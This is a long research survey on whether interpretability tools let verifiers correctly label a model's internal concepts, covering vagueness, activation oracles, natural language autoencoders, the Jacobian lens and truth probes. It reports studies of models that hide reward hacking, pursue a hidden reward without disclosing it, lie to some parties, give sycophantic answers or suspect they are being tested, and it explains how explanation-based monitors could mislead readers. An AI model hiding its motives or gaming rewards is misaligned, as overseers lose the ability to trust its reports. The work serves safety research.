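If a verifier takes a majority vote among the sharpenings, the results can contradict each other. Suppose consenting means being informed and free from pressure, and there are three sharpenings. On the first, a patient is both informed and free from pressure; on the second, only informed; on the third, only free from pressure. By majority vote, the patient is informed and is free from pressure, but did not consent. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) studies ways of combining sharpenings in general, and proves that only two meet certain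 undemanding conditions: supervaluationism, and a close relative that lets some statements be both true and false.

Degree theories give each statement a degree of truth, usually between 0 and 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with a possible curve for "tall", based on a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm scores 0.5 and a man of 185 cm about 0.84. A verifier could draw a similar curve for consent and show how far the machine's sudden switch at 3 mg departs from it. A machine that represented consent as a matter of degree might match the curve.

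Researchers usually interpret a probe's output as a probability, but a degree of truth isn't a probability. Suppose a patient scores 0.5 for being informed and 0.5 for being free from pressure. If the scores are degrees of truth, the usual theory gives the combination the lower of the two, which is 0.5. If they are independent probabilities, the combination gets their product, 0.25. A system that required 0.4 would go ahead in the first case and stop in the second.

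### A new kind of consent

New technology can leave a concept's meaning unsettled by separating things that have always gone together. Shapiro and Roberts discuss an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg was also the one who gave birth. Once these could be different women, past usage no longer settled which of them was the mother.

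Something similar could happen to consent. Suppose a hospital's AI asks patients for permission to use their stored tissue in research, and a verifier finds an internal concept, *M*, that determines which answers the AI accepts. *M* is active if whatever gave the answer had the patient's authority, took account of the relevant facts and was free from deception and pressure. The verifier doesn't know this definition, but compares *M* with people's judgements in 10,000 past cases, including forged signatures, patients who signed without reading the form, and relatives who answered for someone unconscious. *M* matches the judgements every time, so the verifier labels it "consent".

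Patients then start using AI assistants to answer such requests. An assistant considers the facts and agrees, as the patient probably would have, and the patient never hears about the request. *M* is active, so the hospital uses the tissue. A second concept, *N*, has the same definition except that a *person* must give the answer. *N* would be inactive in this case, but it would have passed all 10,000 tests because only people had answered requests until then.

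Past use of "consent" fits both *M* and *N*, so the verifier's label was not simply wrong, unlike the label "black" for a direction in Othello-GPT that meant "mine". People already authorise others, such as relatives, to decide for them, but they haven't decided whether it matters that a relative understands the request as a person does and an assistant doesn't. Hart would say that someone has to choose whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones in the relevant ways.

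A supervaluationist can treat *M* and *N* as two sharpenings and say that the patient neither definitely consented nor definitely didn't. As *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) explains, the philosopher Kit Fine distinguished gaps among actual cases from gaps among possible ones, so the theory can cover cases that haven't happened yet. An epistemicist could say that the patient didn't consent, since Williamson thinks a statement is false if nothing makes it true. Degree theories help less here because there is no quantity like a dose to base the degree on.

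Whichever theory is right, the verifier can use more than the word "consent". "The system also accepts answers from authorised AI assistants" is a true description of *M* that anyone can understand and approve or reject. The argument therefore rules out translating *M* with a single vague word, but not describing it accurately. But to do this, the verifier has to think of AI assistants, or work out *M*'s definition, before the case arises.

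### How far a verifier can avoid the problem

Most decisions may never reach the penumbra of borderline cases. Hart stressed that people follow most laws without a fresh ruling. He thought a rule against killing works well because killing matters so much that few other circumstances change our judgement of it. So a verifier who learns that a machine's plan would kill someone doesn't need a theory of vagueness to judge that plan.

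Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, denied that the words of a rule could settle even the plain cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines their dispute. Fuller asked whether the ban on vehicles would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but excluding it may not serve the rule's purpose. The example is a stronger objection to rules than to translations, since a verifier could translate "vehicle" perfectly and still need to ask whether excluding all vehicles is a good goal.

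A model's answers in clear cases are also poor evidence of how it will answer in unclear ones. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two patients should receive a kidney. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models sometimes preferred the patient that most people had rejected. The study tested moral choices rather than the meaning of a word, but a verifier who tested only the easy choices would have missed this disagreement.

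A translation could instead preserve the vagueness by answering "yes", "no" or "unclear". Dickerson and colleagues tested something similar by letting models choose to flip a coin, which people did fairly often but models rarely did. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The models became more willing to flip a coin, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. These results probably understate how well models can recognise hard cases, because the models had to predict the decisions of individual people, who disagree with each other. A simple statistical model fitted to the same data got only 64% of answers right. Even if models recognised hard cases well, "unclear" would still have borderline cases of its own, and nobody could give examples of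 cases that nobody has foreseen.

People could also decide new cases as they arise. Shapiro and Roberts say that a community can extend an existing word to a new case, refuse to, let the word acquire two meanings, or invent new terms, such as "gestational mother". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends a similar approach for Constitutional AI, a method that trains models to follow written principles. Because the principles are vague, it proposes adding human decisions about varied example cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that Chang doesn't say what sort of AI this applies to, and that she assumes a machine must recognise hard choices as people do.

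According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), asking for clarification only postpones the problem unless the system already has some account of what a value is, because without one it can't tell whether it has understood the answer. Consulting people also doesn't let a verifier determine today whether the machine's concept *M* is consent, because there is no answer until people choose one. If consent is an essentially contested concept, they may never agree, and the verifier can report only whose use of the word *M* matches.

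### Whether powerful systems make unclear cases common

Hart wrote that nature and human invention continually produce cases that share only some features with the familiar ones. An AI system that invents technologies, institutions or ways of persuading people would probably produce such cases faster. They would probably be hard to judge because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of vagueness, people don't develop criteria for cases they have never needed to decide.

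Searching through many plans could make the problem worse. If one plan in a thousand relies on an unclear form of consent, a plan chosen at random will rarely do so, but a planner that compares 10,000 plans will consider about ten that do. If the planner's own concept of consent includes these unclear forms, and they are easier to obtain than ordinary consent, it will tend to choose one of those plans. Designers could require consent that qualifies under every reasonable way of making the concept precise. This would rule out some good plans, and the system would still have to recognise when a case was new. A capable system could also make some cases less doubtful, by discovering facts that settle them or by explaining a disputed choice to the people responsible. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues for the second approach, with models making contested cases clear enough for human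 institutions to act on.

Widespread use may also change the human concept. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when people reuse a model's answers, its first interpretation can become the default and displace the others. If hospitals accepted assistants' answers for ten years, people might come to call that consent. *M* would then match the human concept, but only because people had adopted the machine's boundary without choosing it.

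## Asking a language model to explain its own concepts

An accurate description of a machine's concept may take several sentences. A language model can write them without the labels that a probe needs or the time a person would spend inspecting examples of a sparse autoencoder's features. A copy of the model under study seems an especially good choice, because the model already turns its activations into words whenever it answers a question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which models explained their own computations better than a different model did.

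The explanation also needs interpreting. If the explainer describes a component with the word "harm", the verifier must check whether the explainer uses "harm" as people do. It may not. Gemma, for example, offered "lack" as a word for single-sentence answers. Asking another model to interpret the explanation only produces more words to interpret, so the verifier needs a test that doesn't rely on another description, such as checking whether the explanation predicts what the model will do.

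### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a row of placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, an early layer of the oracle adds a recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling *v* to the same length:

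*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖*.

The oracle then answers in words. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a chatbot was following when the researchers recorded its activations, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it gives the few words that came just before or after the recorded activations.

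The team tested oracles on models that hint at a secret word without stating it, like the one Cywiński and colleagues trained. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task where models secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a prompting trick that didn't use the activations did better than the oracle.

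The oracles also give answers when they have little basis for them. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four of them on secret words and found they were right 17% to 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal, and one oracle gave 100 for both a correct answer and a wrong one. Repeating the question twenty times worked better. That correct answer came back in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. Accuracy and confidence both improved most when the oracle had to choose from a list of the twenty possible words, but a verifier studying an unfamiliar concept has no such list.

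Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles got worse when they were trained on activations from the model they would inspect. They trained models to hint at secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on those models. Where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside oracles that failed to state it.

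A plausible reason is that a word that appears throughout the training data never helps the oracle distinguish between correct answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, goals may be especially hard for such an oracle to report, because a goal that influences everything a model does would be present in nearly all of that model's activations. The effect was smaller in models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

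### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. A natural language autoencoder avoids this limit by using the activation itself as the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

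1. The model under study processes some text, and the researchers record an activation *h* at one layer.
2. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the model, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer where *h* came from, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation.
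4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖*h − ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, writing several explanations of each activation and becoming more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

*FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*,

where *h̄* is the average activation and E means an average over many activations. Always guessing *h̄* scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

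This loss does not require readable English. The verbaliser initially produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore gave both copies a warm start, using summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and described what a model reading them would be "thinking about". The verbaliser was trained to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The explanations are readable largely because training began with one model's guesses about another, and the team acknowledges that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

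### Audits, edits and confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included invented research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover why the model behaved oddly, without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

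In a typical success, the auditor noticed chocolate in a recipe and found an explanation that included the phrase "known reward model biases". That is close to reading a hidden motive directly. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote may have come from information about the biases already in its own weights instead of from the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from a later layer included individual biases but not what connected them.

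Other experiments tested whether the explanations describe something that affects behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were incoherent.

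The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made the model more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model as before. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained no instruction to give them. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something about how the model understood its situation.

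Beliefs are harder to test because nobody can observe them directly. The explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. To check this measure, the team made test prompts more realistic, and separately steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measured rate generally moved in the expected direction. But in a simulated blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

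The explanations also contain confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. False claims like this were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The team worked out these rules from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

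### Swapping the words without changing the score

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the explanations correctly. Suppose we take a trained verbaliser and reconstructor, swap the words "help" and "harm" in everything the verbaliser writes, and make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the explanations would see "help" where the verbaliser originally wrote "harm", and vice versa.

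| | Original pair | Relabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Text a person reads | "plans to help the user" | "plans to harm the user" |
| Text after the reconstructor's correction | "plans to help the user" | "plans to help the user" |
| Reconstructed activation | *ĥ* | *ĥ* |

The relabelled pair reconstructs every activation exactly as before, but a person reading its explanations would believe the opposite of the truth. The same holds for any reversible rewriting *σ* of the explanations. If *AV* is the verbaliser and *AR* the reconstructor, then

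*(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV*.

Causal abstraction has a similar weakness, since swapping "match" and "mismatch" left every intervention score unchanged.

The proof doesn't imply that real autoencoders use words this way, and the warm start makes a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French hardly affected reconstruction, so the pair wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But this test could miss a swap of meanings that survived paraphrasing. Training for reconstruction also did little to correct a bad start in an experiment by Zhang and Turner that Denamganaï describes. An autoencoder with a warm start on implausible explanations reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but an AI judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%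 for the standard version.

Denamganaï then tested directly whether explanations help a reader to separate truth from falsehood. The test used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true statements and up to eight false versions of each, changing one or two details. Another language model acted as the judge and tried to identify the true version from the autoencoder's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation. A judge can spot some false versions without any evidence, so Denamganaï also measured its score when it received an explanation from a different conversation. The gain is

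*(score − floor) / (1 − floor)*,

where the floor is the score with the wrong explanation. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 12%. For Gemma it was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92–100%.

The same judge was much better at telling which of several conversations an explanation described, so the explanations conveyed the general subject but lost most of the details. Comparing them with the transcript is somewhat unfair, because one activation needn't record everything in a conversation, and a linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%. Denamganaï also discarded any false version that a judge reading the conversation failed to reject, which practically guaranteed the transcript a high score. Private meanings don't seem to explain the low gains, because Gemma's reconstructor used Qwen's explanations to pick out true statements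 about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did.

### The Jacobian lens and what models can report

Another tool avoids the relabelling problem by doing without a trained explainer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which ties each word to the model's own tendency to say it. For a layer *ℓ*, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activation would alter the final layer at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this over a thousand texts to get a matrix,

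*J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]*.

Multiplying an activation by *J_ℓ*, then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to words, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say, regardless of what the current text requires.

Each word in the model's vocabulary gets a direction in this way. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance but strongly influences what the model can report. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered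 "Rugby".

They then divided each concept's representation into two parts, the J-space part and the rest, and repeated such swaps with each part separately. Swapping the J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%.

This helps to explain when models can describe their own states, which researchers call introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, 2025) had already found evidence of this ability. In a later version of the test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. They also wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected one. When they had planted nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", a word the lens had already shown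 while the model was reading the prompt. When they added the direction for another word, such as "lightning", the model named that word in most trials. So a model's reports about itself can depend on its real internal state, even when the claim to have noticed something is false.

But a model can also use a concept without being ready to name it. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a story set in the past, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" appeared only if the question was about when the events took place. The model could likewise use the concept behind a goal without the lens showing a word for it.

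The lens can also show only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, includes a replication on a Qwen model whose vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed a phrase meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing the direction for that phrase seemed to make the model worse at resolving the ambiguity. The reviewer suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have the same concept but that the lens can't show it. Part of the original regress also remains, because the lens identifies the word a model would say, and the model might use that word differently from people.

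### Whether the text adds anything to the input

An explanation is of little use if the verifier could have learned the same thing by reading the prompt. Denamganaï proves that when the conversation determines the answer to a question, an explanation can't contain more information about that answer than the conversation does. Explanations are therefore most useful for questions that the conversation leaves open, such as what a model learned in training or why it gave an answer.

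Many tests don't measure this. Li and colleagues (a different group from the Othello researchers) showed that a reader could solve the existing benchmarks for such tools from the input text alone. Karvonen and colleagues adapted a stricter test that Li's group had proposed. They taught models facts about a hundred fictional people, then gave the models only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked an oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% for three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained explainer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. These scores are low, but the oracle was a copy of the original model, which had never learned the facts, so the information must have come from the activations. The secret-word results are good evidence for the same reason.

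The evidence is weaker for natural language autoencoders. Denamganaï cites Anurin, who concluded that much of their reconstruction quality comes from summarising the prompt. Denamganaï also discusses a study in which Blank and colleagues looked for unstated steps in a model's reasoning, such as "iron" when the model gives the chemical symbol for element 26. Autoencoders often found these steps, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. A language model that read only the prompt also did well.

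Denamganaï tested a question that the conversation doesn't settle, namely whether a hint changed the model's answer. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, after prompts that contained hints such as a professor's supposed opinion. Some hints changed the answer, while others pointed to the one the model would have given anyway. The transcripts looked alike, so only a separate run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. Linear probes could tell the two cases apart fairly well from the activations, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no method of judging from the explanations gained more than 8%.

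This result covers one task and one position in the prompt, just before the answer. The explanations of Opus 4.6 did mention the reward for even numbers, so larger models or other positions may give better results. But the explanations in the hint experiment omitted information that had influenced the answer and that a simple probe could find.

A reader of *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reported a similar test of the Jacobian lens. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting hidden hint-following, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. This lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

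### Suggesting hypotheses for other tests

People usually defend these tools by saying that they only have to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then check by other means. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for their themes and looking for independent evidence before fully trusting them. The invited review of the Jacobian lens likewise describes it as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them.

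The best example supporting this defence comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt had given any obvious reason to, and the model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, whose existence doesn't depend on whether the explanations were reliable.

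Other hypotheses are harder to confirm. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence an output, supported this. But the explanations also referred to deception. Because these references appeared only when the model gave its answer, the team inferred that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That inference is reasonable, but the separate method confirmed only where the number came from. It left open what "deception" meant, which would be the important question for a verifier trying to read a goal.

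Agreement between two tools is also weaker evidence if they can make the same mistake. The reviewer notes that the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both seem to rely on how a model represents its vocabulary. Both could therefore misinterpret a concept that has no good word.

Checking the hypotheses a tool suggests also doesn't reveal the ones it misses. A verifier who read all the explanations in the hint experiment would have had no reason to train a probe for hints. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical, because of the compute required, to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An explanation that mentions a hidden motive is worth investigating, but harmless explanations alone are weak evidence that the model has none.

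## Labels that fit in testing and fail elsewhere

A machine concept and its human label *diverge* when they agree on the cases someone has tested but disagree on others. For example, the label "black" fits Othello-GPT's "mine" direction when Black is to move, but not when White is. Divergence is most likely *off-distribution*, meaning in situations unlike those in the training data or the tests. A verifier can't avoid these situations, because a system's behaviour is hardest to predict in new circumstances without knowing its goal.

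### What a low error rate guarantees

Suppose a label disagrees with the machine's concept in 0.1% of test cases. If each kind of case *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the test, and the label is wrong for a fraction *eᵢ* of that kind, the overall error is

*ε = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …*

A label with an overall error of 0.1% can still be wrong every time for a kind of case that makes up less than 0.1% of the test. In a test of 100,000 hospital records, the label "consent" could be wrong for nearly all of the 100 patients who agreed through an interpreter and right for everyone else.

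A label's error rate can rise when some kinds of case become more common than they were in the test. If no kind becomes more than *k* times as common, the error rate grows at most *k*-fold, because each kind adds at most *k* times as much error as before. If the label was wrong on 0.1% of test cases, and patients who use an interpreter also made up 0.1% of them, then in a clinic where 20% of patients use one, those cases are 200 times as common. The error rate could rise to 200 × 0.1%, or 20%. Once *k* reaches 1,000, the limit is 100% and no longer rules out any error rate. No value of *k* is large enough to cover a kind of case that never appeared in the test. A planner that searches for plans the label wrongly approves can also make *k* very large.

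A larger test reduces only one of the two factors. If a label makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate under the same conditions is below about 0.03%. With *k* = 100, its error rate under other conditions could still be about 3%.

### Two probes with perfect test scores

Researchers have tested the concept of truth for divergence more thoroughly than any other, partly because a reliable truth probe could help catch a model lying. Most of these studies report AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and a score near 0 means the probe ranks cases almost exactly backwards.

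*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a probe's label can be ambiguous. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer is always the answer the game requires, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is supposed to detect the true answer or the required one. With rivals, the two answers are always opposites.

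Jayabahu trained a Gemma model by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. On conversations with rivals, a truth probe trained on allies scored 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which suggests that the model still represented the truth. In a Llama model, two probes that differed only in the system prompt used in their training conversations classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Testing on allies alone would have given a verifier no reason to prefer either probe.

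The prompt stated the bit, so the successful probes may have been reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance in the early layers and reached 1.000 in later ones, which is hard to explain by copying. However, no model lied reliably in that version.

### Why studies of truth probes disagree

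Several studies have found that truth probes generalise well. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions, and on questions about a supplied text. The probes did better than guessing on all of these. Results were more consistent in stronger models. Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, but on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

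Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success in their tests with negation, "and" and "or", which is a low standard for a safety check. They also used a probe to filter a model's trivia answers, which raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Their figures imply that the probe still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Changing the topic may be a weak test either way. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored perfectly on the other two. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more encouraging. Its probes were trained on a large collection of falsehoods and generally detected sabotage by AI agents better than the other monitors tested.

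Studies that vary more than the topic of the test sentences find more failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were nearly perfect on these sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, and they began to classify both kinds correctly only in the middle layers.

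Even in later layers, probes transferred poorly to harder statements. One set of statements said how many of five listed cities were in a particular country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore represented something about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe had not learned to detect it. Transfer also depended on the prompt. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on facts about cities when the model only read the statements, but scored 0.96 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct.

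In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others and on most existing tests of honesty. It failed on two kinds of lying, with scores around 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie because it went against the expectation of dishonesty.

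A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as a probe trained only on that dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some directions that distinguish true from false in many domains and others that do so in only a few. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these. If it fails in other domains, the model may still have a general direction, and success in a few similar domains doesn't prove that the probe has found one.

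This explains much of the conflict, but part of it arises because "truthful" means factually correct in some of these datasets and keeping to the model's first answer in the sycophancy data. The probe trained on all the datasets can't be detecting factual truth alone, because it had to classify true statements as lies in the pretence data. A verifier who labelled the probe's direction "truth" would be wrong on the pretence data, despite the probe's excellent scores.

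Rewording can also weaken the distinction a probe is trained to detect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, putting them in Yoda's word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so poor transfer couldn't explain the results. In all four model families, true and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text. Translation made them harder to separate than its effect on the text's predictability would suggest.

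In the same study, negating the statements barely reduced performance, at least with nonlinear probes. This suggests that older probes' failures on negation often came from the probes rather than from the model's representation. The results for typos are less worrying than they look, since a model that can't interpret a garbled sentence shouldn't be expected to represent whether it is true. A verifier would still get unreliable answers about such sentences, even with a correct label for the direction.

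### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

Sparse autoencoder features usually get their labels from the inputs that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already shown how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these collections could have given the neuron a convincing label that didn't fit the other two.

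The same thing happened with directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose at random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. BERT represents similar sentences similarly, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing labels on several datasets.

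Newer methods also test weaker activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that, for features that are harder to interpret, accuracy fell sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore takes examples from every quarter of a feature's activation range. One language model writes a description of the feature, and another uses it to predict when the feature will be active, including on difficult inputs that activate a similar feature instead.

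Even these examples don't show which cases a feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's examples, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so poorly written texts don't explain the misses. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" had this defect, a verifier could monitor it and still miss half the harmful requests.

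These gaps can be quite arbitrary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool, *DECODE*, to help experts check automatic labels. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. The automatic labels had seemed accurate when each feature was considered alone.

By a rough estimate, about half of the 16,384 features in that study had good explanations. The three experts each gave final labels by hand to at most 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. A rule based only on automatic scores was too lenient. On a smaller set that one of the researchers labelled with a language model's help, it approved the explanations of 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern.

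A label can also be accurate but too broad. McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 101 were labelled "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, some of these were active mainly in algebra or scientific writing. The usual score measures how well a label predicts when a feature will be active, so it doesn't penalise a label for fitting many other features. McCann proposes also testing whether a label distinguishes texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one.

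### Ruling out wrong labels

The simplest remedy is to vary the tests. Varied tests can rule out any label that often fails on a kind of case they include, and they reduce *k* by making the test more like the conditions the system will be used in. But they have to include cases where the intended concept and the other candidates would give different results. Adding a thousand topics would not have helped Jayabahu's first probe if the model had been talking to an ally every time.

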